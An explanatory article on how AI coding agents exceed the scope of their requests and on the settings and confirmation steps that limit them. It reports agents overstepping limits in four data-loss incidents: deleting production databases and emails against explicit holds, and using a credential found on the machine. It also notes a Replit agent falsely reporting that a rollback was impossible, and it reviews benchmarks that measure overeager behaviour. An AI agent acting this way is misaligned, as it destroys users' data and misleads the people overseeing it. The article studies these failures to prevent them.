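# Scope limits and confirmation steps for AI agents that act in software environments

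## What an agent can access, what it was asked to do, and who confirms

An AI agent is a language model with tools that act on a computer, such as a command shell, a file editor, a web browser or a set of cloud credentials. Programmers use agents to write and test code, tidy repositories, manage jobs on shared machines and deploy software. The tools usually allow far more than a request requires, and agents sometimes take actions that their users did not ask for and would have refused. Users can prevent this by including a scope statement in the request, which sets the limits of the job, such as "only touch the files in this folder". The software can also prevent it with a confirmation step, in which it stops before an action and waits for the user's approval.

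### The tool-call loop

A language model produces text but cannot run anything itself. In *How tool use works*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. This other software is called a harness. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are harnesses for programming work.

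Bolin (2026) describes the agent's cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness builds a prompt from the user's message, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run `ls`, which lists a folder's contents. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which ends the turn and hands control back to the user. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

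The harness sits between the request and its execution, so it can refuse a call or hold it for approval regardless of what the model has written. However, it can only allow or block a tool call as a whole, and one call can carry a script with hundreds of separate effects. Codex also has a sandbox, an operating-system restriction on which files and network addresses a command can reach, but Bolin notes that it covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

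### Three sets and a branch clean-up

An agent's access, *A*, is the set of actions that its tools and credentials technically allow. The authorised scope, *S*, is the set of actions and targets the user has approved, in words or by clear implication. The set of actions the agent takes, *D*, always lies inside *A*. The problem is out-of-scope actions, which are in *D* but not in *S* (written *D* \ *S*).

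Suppose a team keeps its code in a shared git repository with 240 branches (parallel lines of work) on the server. One programmer also has 14 local branches on a laptop, five of them finished. The programmer tells an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning those five. The agent deletes them, then uses a single command to delete the 38 branches on the server that have had no new work in ninety days.

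The credential covers every branch in both places, so *A* contains 254 possible deletions. *S* contains 5 and *D* contains 43. Of the deletions in *D*, 38 (88%) were out of scope. The credential allowed up to 249 out-of-scope deletions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) includes examples adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The second user had plainly authorised cancelling a job, but not that particular job, which may have belonged to someone else.

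*S* is the hardest of the three sets to establish. An administrator can work out *A* from the configuration and the credentials, at least in principle, and a log of tool calls records *D*. But *S* exists partly in the user's head. "Clean up old branches" leaves open what counts as old, whether to include branches on the server, and whose branches are meant. Another programmer could type the same words, want exactly those 38 branches gone, and be annoyed at an agent that stopped after five.

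### Why least privilege leaves a gap

The standard answer in computer security is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job needs. This shrinks *A*. If the programmer's agent had lacked permission to delete anything on the server, the worst outcome would have been the loss of nine local branches that the programmer wanted to keep. Limiting access this way takes little effort when somebody knows in advance what the job will be.

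Suppose, though, that a week later the programmer wants five finished branches removed from the server. This requires permission to delete branches there, which repository hosts normally grant for the whole repository, except for a few branches that administrators protect by name. Hosts don't grant it only for the branches a person has finished with, so permission to delete the five also allows deleting the other 235. Someone could write a rule that names the five, but that person would have to specify the branches more precisely than the request did.

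In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) argues that a permission rule determines whether a type of action is allowed, but not whether a particular use of it should happen now. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers and found that none of the six on access control dealt with harmless-looking actions outside the user's request. This count is weak evidence, since six papers is a small sample and Rashidi offers the diagnosis as an interpretation, but the argument holds without it. One of the six systems, PORTICO, issues permissions that expire when a subtask closes. That would keep a permission to delete branches from carrying over into the next job, but it would not have saved the 38 branches, which the agent deleted during the job the permission was for.

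Narrow permissions also take work to maintain, and people widen them to avoid interruptions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. A Python program can do nearly anything its user can, so this rule restores most of the access the sandbox removed.

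### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. In overeager behaviour, the agent correctly identifies the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it came across or deleting something that seemed to be in the way. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges the blast radius, meaning how far an action's effects reach and how hard they are to undo, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy or a colleague's branch as its own. In prompt injection, an attacker diverts the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in a file, web page or tool output. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this last case in practice, though it tested every new model for it.

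Any of the four could produce the 38 deletions with the same command, and blocking that command would work equally well against all of them. A clearer request does little against an attacker's text or a model with other aims, but an agent that is trying to help and has overshot or misread the situation might well stop at a plainly stated limit, or ask. Scope statements and confirmation steps are therefore mainly for preventing overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, which are hard to tell apart from the commands alone. Deleting the branches was overeager if the agent's working notes recorded that they belonged to colleagues, and a mistake if the notes treated them as the programmer's own.

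### Approval settings and their defaults

Harnesses let the user choose how much an agent can do without asking. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. In the terms above, the sandbox reduces *A*, while an approval is a chance to keep *D* inside *S*. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation of Claude Code's permission modes. The main options compare roughly as follows.

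| Setting | Runs without a question | Everything else | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm nearly every change | Reading files | The user decides | Manual | "Untrusted" policy (retired) |
| Confirm at a boundary | Edits in the project folder and some or all local commands there | The user decides | acceptEdits | Ask for approval |
| Fixed limits, no questions | Whatever the allow-list or sandbox permits | The harness refuses | dontAsk | Approval policy "never", with a sandbox |
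| Automatic check | Reading and editing in the project folder; in Codex, also sandboxed commands | A model decides | Auto | Auto-review |
| No check | Nearly everything | Nearly nothing is left | bypassPermissions | Full access |

An allow-list is a set of actions that the user approves in advance, such as running one particular test command. Users can combine allow-lists with most of the other settings. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent reads files and proposes a plan but edits nothing until the user accepts it.

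During 2026, Claude Code's default changed from Manual to Auto mode, in which a second model, the permission checker, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced the change for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and Vonk's *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) dates the switch to 14 August. By November, Auto was the default on every plan and cloud provider for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Unattended runs start in Manual, and because nobody is there to answer, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the user has set up a rule or program to grant it.

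Codex still asks the user for approval by default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Codex then edits files and runs routine commands in the current workspace, and asks before it uses the internet or goes beyond the workspace. In one illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues count 720 of 10,000 actions that crossed that boundary and would each have interrupted the user. On 20 August, OpenAI retired the stricter policy of asking before every command that changes something, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026).

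Each product would therefore handle the branch clean-up differently. Deleting branches on a server requires network access, so Codex in its default mode would ask the programmer for approval. Claude Code in its default mode would send the command to the checker. With full access in Codex or bypassPermissions in Claude Code, the command would run without either step.

Users don't always keep the default confirmation settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Manual was still the default in Claude Code, newer users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 prior sessions did so in over 40%. By Anthropic's count in March, users accepted 93% of the prompts they did see.

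Practice varies more widely outside programming. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents as of the end of 2025. Command-line agents asked users to confirm file edits and commands. Several browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, and two, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to intervene during a run. The Index is based on public documentation and correspondence with developers, not on tests of the agents' behavior.

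### What makes an action irreversible

How much an out-of-scope action matters depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, or about 8,000 calls, were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. This estimate is uncertain because a Claude model classified each call separately and could not see whether a backup existed or what the next call did.

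Backups matter because whether a command can be undone depends mostly on its surroundings and only partly on the command itself. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last saved state, which changes nothing if there is no unsaved work but destroys any uncommitted edits. Claude Code therefore checks for unsaved work before such a command and shows the result to the permission checker. Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder skip the checker partly because the user can review them through version control, the system that stores a project's successive states. OpenAI recommends that Codex start in read-only mode in folders without version control.

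Claude Code's acceptEdits mode suits people who prefer to inspect changes afterwards, but it also lets `rm`, the command that deletes files, run without a prompt inside the project folder. If `rm` removes a file that was never committed, git has no copy of it and the list of changes doesn't show the deletion.

Some of an agent's actions have effects outside the machine that can't be fully undone. The owner of a leaked password can change it but cannot retrieve the copies, and nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. Even when a copy of lost data survives, someone must notice the loss before the copy expires and have the permissions and knowledge to restore it.

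The 38 branches show how uneven this can be within one command. A git branch is a name that points to saved work, and deleting the branch removes the name. Suppose 31 of the branches had already been merged into the main line of code, so deleting them lost only the names. Five more held unmerged work that colleagues still have on their own machines, and each colleague can restore it in a few minutes after learning of the deletion. The last two belonged to someone who has left the company and whose laptop has been wiped by the IT department. Their work now exists only as leftover data on the server, until the hosting service deletes it.

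## Four incidents in which agents deleted data

Between July 2025 and September 2026, agents erased a customer's database on the platform Replit, more than 200 emails of a research director at Meta, the live data of a company that makes car-rental software, and about 48,000 files of a Windows project. The person affected described each loss publicly. Four safeguards could have prevented losses like these: access too narrow to do the damage, a clear target, a confirmation instruction that stayed in the model's context (the text it receives with each query), and a correct understanding of what a command would affect.

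### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build web applications by describing them to an agent, and it hosts the finished applications and their databases. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, used it to build a front end for a database of business contacts. The work took nine days, according to a press report reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin then declared a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025), which was supposed to prevent any change to production, the live system. According to screenshots that SFist (2025) describes, he had also told the agent to always show proposed changes before making them.

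The agent made changes anyway. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from some database queries and then ran destructive commands on live data. Dhaka Stream reports that SaaStr lost the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. SaaStr's team had assumed that the version under development had a separate database, but there was only one, so commands that would have been harmless on test data destroyed real records.

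A freeze is about as clear as a scope statement can be, since it authorises no changes. But this one didn't restrict the agent's access. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against unauthorised code changes, and says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The missing barrier was narrow access, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to add by separating development databases from production ones.

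The reason the instructions failed is harder to establish. The agent wrote afterwards that it had disregarded the order to show changes first. But Lemkin's questions may have put that order back into its context, so the admission doesn't prove that the order was in context when the agent deleted the data.

Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback, according to Jack Vanlightly, who writes about software systems. The agent had told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described how to roll back to an earlier checkpoint, which also reverses database changes.

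### OpenClaw, February 2026

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an agent called OpenClaw to manage her email. It ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and, according to TechBriefly (2026), ended the request with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. When Yue connected it to her larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

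Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the conversation. The agent searched the inbox and then issued a command, labelled "Nuclear option", to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue asked it what was going on, but it did not stop. She wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini, where she killed all the processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

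Windows Central attributes the failure to context compaction. The prompt grows with every tool call, and a model can only take in a limited amount of text. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Any instruction that the summary leaves out no longer affects the model.

Suppose the limit is 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and each batch of 20 emails adds 10,000. A test inbox of 100 emails adds 50,000 tokens and never triggers compaction. An inbox of 2,000 emails reaches the limit after the first 400, and the harness has to compact the conversation several times before the agent finishes. Yue's instruction would be roughly 25 tokens, or about 0.01% of the text to be summarised. The agent could work on a small inbox for weeks without this problem appearing, because the instruction would stay in context the whole time.

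A lost restriction is also harder to notice than a lost task. If a summary drops the task, the agent has nothing to do and will probably ask, but if it drops only "wait for approval", the remaining instruction to "sort out which emails to delete" still makes sense by itself.

This explanation fits the events but is not certain. CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, notes that Yue's exact setup is unknown and that nobody has independently confirmed that compaction removed the instruction. The agent may still have had the instruction in context when it deleted the emails.

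The two explanations call for different remedies. OpenClaw keeps a file called MEMORY.md that survives compaction, and 3DTested reports that the agent edited this file after the incident. The model can still see a rule stored there, but it might not follow it. *Otto Support*, by the security firm Bishop Fox, recommends keeping the confirmation mechanism outside the agent's conversation, since an agent that controls the confirmation prompt can confirm its own actions. A harness that held every delete command for approval would have worked under either explanation.

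Narrower access would also have prevented the deletions. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made with permission only to read her email. Gmail lets users grant an application read-only access, and she could have widened it after seeing the suggestions. The damage was probably reversible, because the command in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

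### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, Cursor, a programming tool, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that programmers use for testing. The agent found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

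The agent had no credential for this, so it searched for one and found an API token, a string that lets software issue commands to Railway without a password. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` command with the volume's ID. Railway carried it out at once, and the whole process took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

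Crane and Railway disagree about parts of this incident. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published after Railway had recovered the data.

| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Created to add and remove custom domains, with no warning that it could do anything else | An account-scoped token, the broadest kind Railway offers |
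| Narrower tokens | Railway had none limited by operation, environment or resource | Railway had tokens for one workspace, one project or one environment, but did not make the choice obvious |
| Where the agent found it | In a file unrelated to the task | On the user's machine |
| Backups | In the same volume as the data | User backups looked unavailable after the deletion; Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite |

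The two accounts of the token are compatible because Crane describes why PocketOS created it, and Abdelwahab describes what it could do. Railway is the better authority on whether its product offers narrower tokens, but Crane's complaint is still partly valid. The three narrower options limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions no token that allows only domain changes. If the domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete the volume.

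Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab names the file that held the token. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mishaps, reports that the agent found the token by scanning the company's code, but where it was stored remains unsettled. The location matters because any agent working on the project could read a token stored with the code, whereas a sandbox that restricted reading to the project folder would have hidden one stored elsewhere on the machine.

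Accounts also differ on whether PocketOS gave the agent access to production. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says that the company allowed it to operate with production-level access. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a customer's AI was "granted" a token with full permissions, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane replied to critics, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. Technically, the agent had access to production as soon as it could read the token, whatever PocketOS intended. But using the token was outside its authorised scope, since nobody had asked it to delete anything or look for credentials.

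When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the volume was shared between environments. If that is accurate, the agent's overeager action became a disaster because it misread the target. Deleting a staging volume would also have been out of scope, but would have done far less damage.

Crane argues that the agent also broke its written safety rules. The rule the agent quoted barred destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. A reasonable reader would extend the rule to deleting a database, though its wording does not cover a command sent to a hosting company.

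Crane wants services like Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message. This would at least have interrupted the agent. An approval prompt in the harness that showed only the command might have helped less, because the command identified the volume by a string beginning "3d2c42fb" and did not show that it held production data. To have a good reason to refuse, the programmer would have had to look up the ID or question why a staging task required deleting a volume.

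On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Crane reported that Railway had recovered the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive stepping in.

Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but the command the agent used took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for commands sent by software. The delay does not keep an agent within its scope, but it would give a company in PocketOS's position two days to notice a deletion before the data is erased.

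### Claude Code and the Windows junctions, September 2026

The fullest account of the fourth incident is Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), in Russian. A developer had asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of a project on the same Windows computer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that this was part of a larger repair of software for analysing stock-options data, and that most of the repair went well. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

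The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another folder elsewhere on the disk. If the old copy has a junction called `data` that points to the live project's `data` folder, a program that opens the junction and deletes the files inside is deleting the live files, because the copy has no `data` files of its own. A safe clean-up removes only the junction, not the files it leads to. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script left the junctions in place and emptied the folders they pointed to.

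The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer believes that the other 48,218, or 87% of the total, belonged to the live project. The deletion took 103 seconds. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

Of the four barriers, only the correct reading of the command was plainly missing. The request had a clear target, and deleting the old mirror was a reasonable way to refresh it. A scope statement such as "delete only the old mirror" would probably have changed nothing, because the agent was already trying to do that. A confirmation step would have shown the developer a script for clearing the mirror, and they would have had good reason to approve it unless they noticed how it handled junctions.

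A trial run that listed the files without deleting them would have been more useful. The list would have included more than seven times as many files as the mirror itself contained, and if the script had resolved the file paths, they would have pointed to the live project. A sandbox might also have stopped the script, but Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

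The script also damaged the `.git` folder, where git keeps a project's earlier versions. The developer had no current copy on another server, and SC Media UK describes the file history as unrecoverable. Version control is a weaker safeguard when the only copy of the history is in the folder the agent is editing.

In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum about another product, a user describes losing about 240 GB of data on a drive to which they had redirected Windows folders such as Downloads.

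### How much incident reports can establish

The evidence for these four incidents varies in quality. Replit and Railway both confirmed that an agent had deleted a customer's production data, and Railway published the command. The only source for the September incident is one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes. Antipov found no independent confirmation of its scale. SC Media UK cites TechRadar as its source, so its article adds little evidence.

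Accounts written during a crisis also go out of date. Crane posted that three months of reservations were gone and that Railway could not say whether recovery was possible. Both statements may have been fair at the time, but they kept circulating. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss". Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, correctly reported the recovery but named Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, which Anysphere makes.

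The people reporting these incidents also have a stake in how they are described. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed two suppliers. In its reply, Railway admitted a flaw in its product and promoted several of its other products. Even an honest reporter can blame the wrong program. One developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping uncommitted work, then traced the losses to a tool they had built themselves.

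The agents' confessions deserve less weight than the press gave them. When a model is asked why it deleted something, it produces a plausible explanation from the conversation, including the user's accusations. It has no separate record of what caused the action. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a rollback existed, which could be checked. Command logs are much better evidence, and the count of 55,550 deletions is useful mainly because it came from a log.

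Published incidents are also a skewed sample, because dramatic failures are more likely to be reported. An alignment director whose agent ignores her, or a company that loses its database in nine seconds, makes a better story than an agent that deletes three unneeded files or stops and asks. This makes disasters look more typical than they are. Small losses that nobody noticed are also missing, so the published cases could understate how often agents exceed their scope while overstating how much damage they usually do.

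The reports also omit the number of sessions in which an agent could have deleted something but did not, so they don't show how often deletions happen. Reports have continued with newer models, including Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* from August 2026. But if reports rise fivefold while the number of sessions rises tenfold, the rate of reported incidents per session halves. Vendors can count sessions, and OpenAI has published its own report of unrequested deletions. Researchers can measure rates by giving agents the same task many times and recording how often they go beyond it.

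## An experiment that removes the statement of permission from the prompt

In *Overeager Coding Agents* (May 2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues measured how often coding agents do things nobody asked for during harmless tasks. They built a generator, Overeager-Gen, and used it to produce Overeager-Bench, a set of 500 test scenarios. They ran these with six models in four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. In a smaller experiment, they gave an agent each task twice, once with a scope statement and once without.

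### What counts as overeager

An action is overeager under their definition if it meets two conditions. The user's request does not authorise it, and it either changes files or reads a file that the scenario marks as sensitive. In the notation used earlier, let Δ(*d*) be the set of files that an action *d* adds, alters or deletes, and let *M* be the set of sensitive files. Then *d* is overeager when

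*d* ∉ *S*, and either Δ(*d*) ≠ ∅ or *d* reads a file in *M*.

The researchers illustrate this with a clean-up task involving five files. The agent deletes a stale-looking settings file that turns out to hold the only copy of the production credentials. The deletion meets the second condition because it changes the disk. It also meets the first, because a request to clear clutter does not cover a file that somebody still needs.

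The definition does not depend on how much harm an action does. Deleting a spare copy of the credentials would count as overeager just as much as deleting the only copy. If the scenario marks the file as sensitive, an agent that opened it to check whether it was safe to delete would also count as overeager, even though that check might have saved the credentials.

The definition also covers only files. In the PocketOS incident, reading the Railway token could have met it, but the command that destroyed the database would not have, because it changed nothing on the local disk. The benchmark partly compensates with rules that search the log for particular commands, including network commands.

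### Scripts, traps and logs

Each scenario consists of a request, a folder of files, rules for recognising success and a set of traps. A trap is a rule that detects one particular out-of-scope action during a run, such as deleting a named file. The researchers made 101 scenarios by hand, covering 24 types of overreach such as collecting credentials and disabling safety checks. They then generated five variants of each scenario.

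A scenario is useful only if its traps separate careful behaviour from careless behaviour. To check this, the researchers wrote three scripts for each scenario, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager, and compared the sets of traps that they triggered:

*T*(cautious) ⊆ *T*(moderate) ⊆ *T*(overeager), with *T*(cautious) ≠ *T*(overeager).

In one clean-up scenario, the cautious script removes temporary files and triggers no traps. The moderate script deletes an old database file from a folder called `legacy` and triggers one trap. The overeager script deletes all of `legacy` and a second folder, `old_scripts`, and triggers both traps. The scenario therefore passes.

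In this check, the researchers rejected only five of the 505 candidates, all of them near-duplicates of other scenarios. They wrote both the scripts and the traps, so a pass confirms that the traps can distinguish between the scripts, but a user might still disagree about which actions are out of scope.

To record what an agent did, the researchers placed stand-ins for 31 commands, including `rm`, `git` and `curl`, where the shell would find them before the real ones. Each stand-in logged the call with its time, arguments and folder. Edits made with a harness's built-in file tools bypass the shell, so the researchers also collected the harness's own event log and compared the files before and after the run. They then scored each run using fixed rules and no language model, counting it as overeager if at least one trap fired. They can change a rule and rescore old runs without repeating them.

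### With and without the consent block

For the paired experiment, the researchers hand-picked 76 scenarios to cover the different types of overreach. Each scenario has two prompts, only one of which includes a block headed "Scope of consent" stating what the user permits. The files, traps and scoring rules are the same for both. The researchers ran both versions in Claude Code with three models: GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

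| Model | Overeager with the block | Overeager without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0 of 76 (0.0%) | 13 of 76 (17.1%) | 0.00024 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 16 of 76 (21.1%) | 0.0044 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 12 of 76 (15.8%) | 0.035 |

Removing the block raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the scenarios whose outcome differs between the two versions. GLM-4.6 had 13 such scenarios, and all 13 went from clean to overeager when the block was removed. If the block had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of all 13 going in one given direction would then be (1/2)¹³, or 1 in 8,192. Doubling this to allow for either direction gives a p-value of 1 in 4,096, or about 0.00024.

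For the other two models, the researchers assumed that no scenario produced overeager behaviour in both versions, the assumption least favourable to their claim. On that assumption, 16 scenarios changed in one direction and 3 in the other for MiniMax-M2.7, compared with 12 and 3 for Sonnet 4.6.

A small p-value makes coincidence unlikely within these runs, but it doesn't establish that the effect would be as large elsewhere. When the researchers repeated the no-block version with MiniMax-M2.7 and a different random seed, the rate fell from 21.1% to 6.6% (from 16 scenarios to 5), a drop almost as large as the effect they were measuring.

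The full benchmark gives a second estimate. Its 500 scenarios vary five features at once, including the style of the prompt, the number of files and how clearly the user sets the limits. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the agent was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios that gave no indication of the limits, 12.2% of those with a hint in a README file and 11.8% of those that stated what was out of scope. The difference between the first and last groups is 2.6 points, with a rough 95% interval of −5 to +10 points, which includes zero but not 17.1. With MiniMax-M2.7, the groups ranked in the same order, and the difference was 3.1 points and equally uncertain.

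The researchers attribute the smaller effect to dilution by the other features, but varying those features makes an average effect harder to detect, not necessarily smaller. The consent text probably matters a great deal in some scenarios and hardly at all in most, and the 76 scenarios included unusually many where it matters. The researchers suggest something similar when they call the 17.1 points an upper bound from a sensitive group. Agents were still overeager in about 20 of the 169 scenarios with an explicit limit.

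### The same model in four harnesses

The researchers found larger differences when they kept the model the same and changed the harness. The table gives overeager rates on the 500 scenarios for the three models they ran in all four harnesses.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
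| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands had the lowest rate with every model and completed slightly more tasks than the other harnesses, so inactivity doesn't explain its low rate. The researchers credit its "ask-to-continue" design, which they contrast with three permissive harnesses. However, they had turned off confirmation prompts for the experiment, including in OpenHands, so its agents did not stay in scope because a person was approving their actions. The cause could have been OpenHands' standing instructions, its tools or a tendency to end the turn early, and the experiment does not separate these.

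The most striking figure, 27.7% for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, may not cover all 500 runs in its group. The researchers report that 91.2% of runs in this group triggered no critical trap, so 8.8% triggered at least one. That would be 44 of 500 runs, but they count only 14 critical traps in the whole group. The numbers fit if the group contained about 159 runs, since 14 of 159 is 8.8% and 44 of 159 is 27.7%. If so, the rate leaves out most of the runs and could be too high or too low, depending on which scenarios are left. There would almost certainly still be a gap with OpenHands, though it might not be 26.6 points.

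The scoring rules also produced false alarms. Two people reviewed 50 runs, 25 of which the rules had flagged as overeager, and the researchers counted 19 of those flags as correct. The other six all came from one type of trap, which involves programs that check a file and then use it after something else could have changed it. A missing file could trigger these traps, because a rule such as "this file contains no lock" is true of a file that doesn't exist. Only 15 of the 500 scenarios use this type of trap, so the false alarms could inflate a rate from the full set by at most 3 percentage points, or a rate from 159 runs by at most 9. These false alarms can't explain the difference between Claude Code and OpenHands.

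The two reviewers disagreed about six runs, and both considered only 14 of the 25 flagged runs overeager. The researchers report that the rules missed nothing, but the reviewers worked from the first 200 characters of the prompt, the verdict, the names of the traps that fired and whether the task was complete. They therefore had little chance of noticing an action the rules had missed.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reported the opposite ranking. The team ran four harnesses with five models, 500 times for each combination. OpenHands had the highest average overeager rate, at 36.2%, while the other three ranged from 11.2% to 16.1%. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 42.8% in OpenHands, compared with 1.1% in the first study, and 19.6% in Claude Code.

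SNARE used the same versions of Claude Code and OpenHands but changed the scoring. It counts a run as overeager if a trap fires or if the run ends with any file added or missing that the task did not call for. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this includes files the user would have accepted. The second rule appears to account for most of the runs counted as overeager. The overall rate was 19.5%, but in the logs that the team plotted, traps alone fired in an average of between 1.6% and 6.5% of runs. The SNARE rate therefore combines untidy behavior, such as leaving a scratch file in the folder, with dangerous behavior, such as deleting credentials.

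SNARE is also designed to find failures. After every ten runs, a sampling algorithm directs part of the remaining budget to the kinds of scenario in which the agent has been overeager most often. The software adds one or two pressures to each scenario, such as "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes" or a bait file containing an access key. One of these additions is "Feel free to clean up anything else", which a reasonable agent could take as permission for deletions that a trap might detect. The resulting rates measure how often the method can provoke overreach, and would probably be lower in ordinary work.

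In both studies, the harness mattered more than the model. In SNARE, the harness accounted for 56% of the variation explained by the statistical model, the AI model alone for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for 23%. But the studies do not establish which harness is safest. For a user worried about lost data or exposed credentials, the first ranking is probably more relevant, because its traps target specific acts that cause such harm.

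### Obeying a limit and matching its text

The paper reporting the consent experiment concludes that once a prompt states the authorised scope, the agent stops working out the boundaries and starts "pattern-matching" the declaration. Rashidi repeats this interpretation. It is sound as advice to people who build benchmarks, because a prompt that states a limit can't test whether the agent would have inferred it.

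This explanation of what the agent is doing goes further than the evidence. An agent that understood and obeyed the consent block would produce the same figures as one that became cautious whenever it saw the heading. A third version of each prompt, with a block in the same format that permitted the trapped action, could distinguish the two. An agent that understood the text would take the action when the task called for it, while one that reacted only to the heading would still hold back.

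Removing the block can also change *S* itself, which makes the two versions harder to compare. If a line in the block is the only thing ruling out a deletion, the user may accept that deletion once the line is gone, yet the same trap still fires. This doubt doesn't apply to every scenario. In one, a file contains the words "do not delete", and deleting it is out of scope whatever the prompt contains. Some of GLM-4.6's 13 changed scenarios may be failures to infer an obvious limit, and others may be reasonable readings of a vaguer request.

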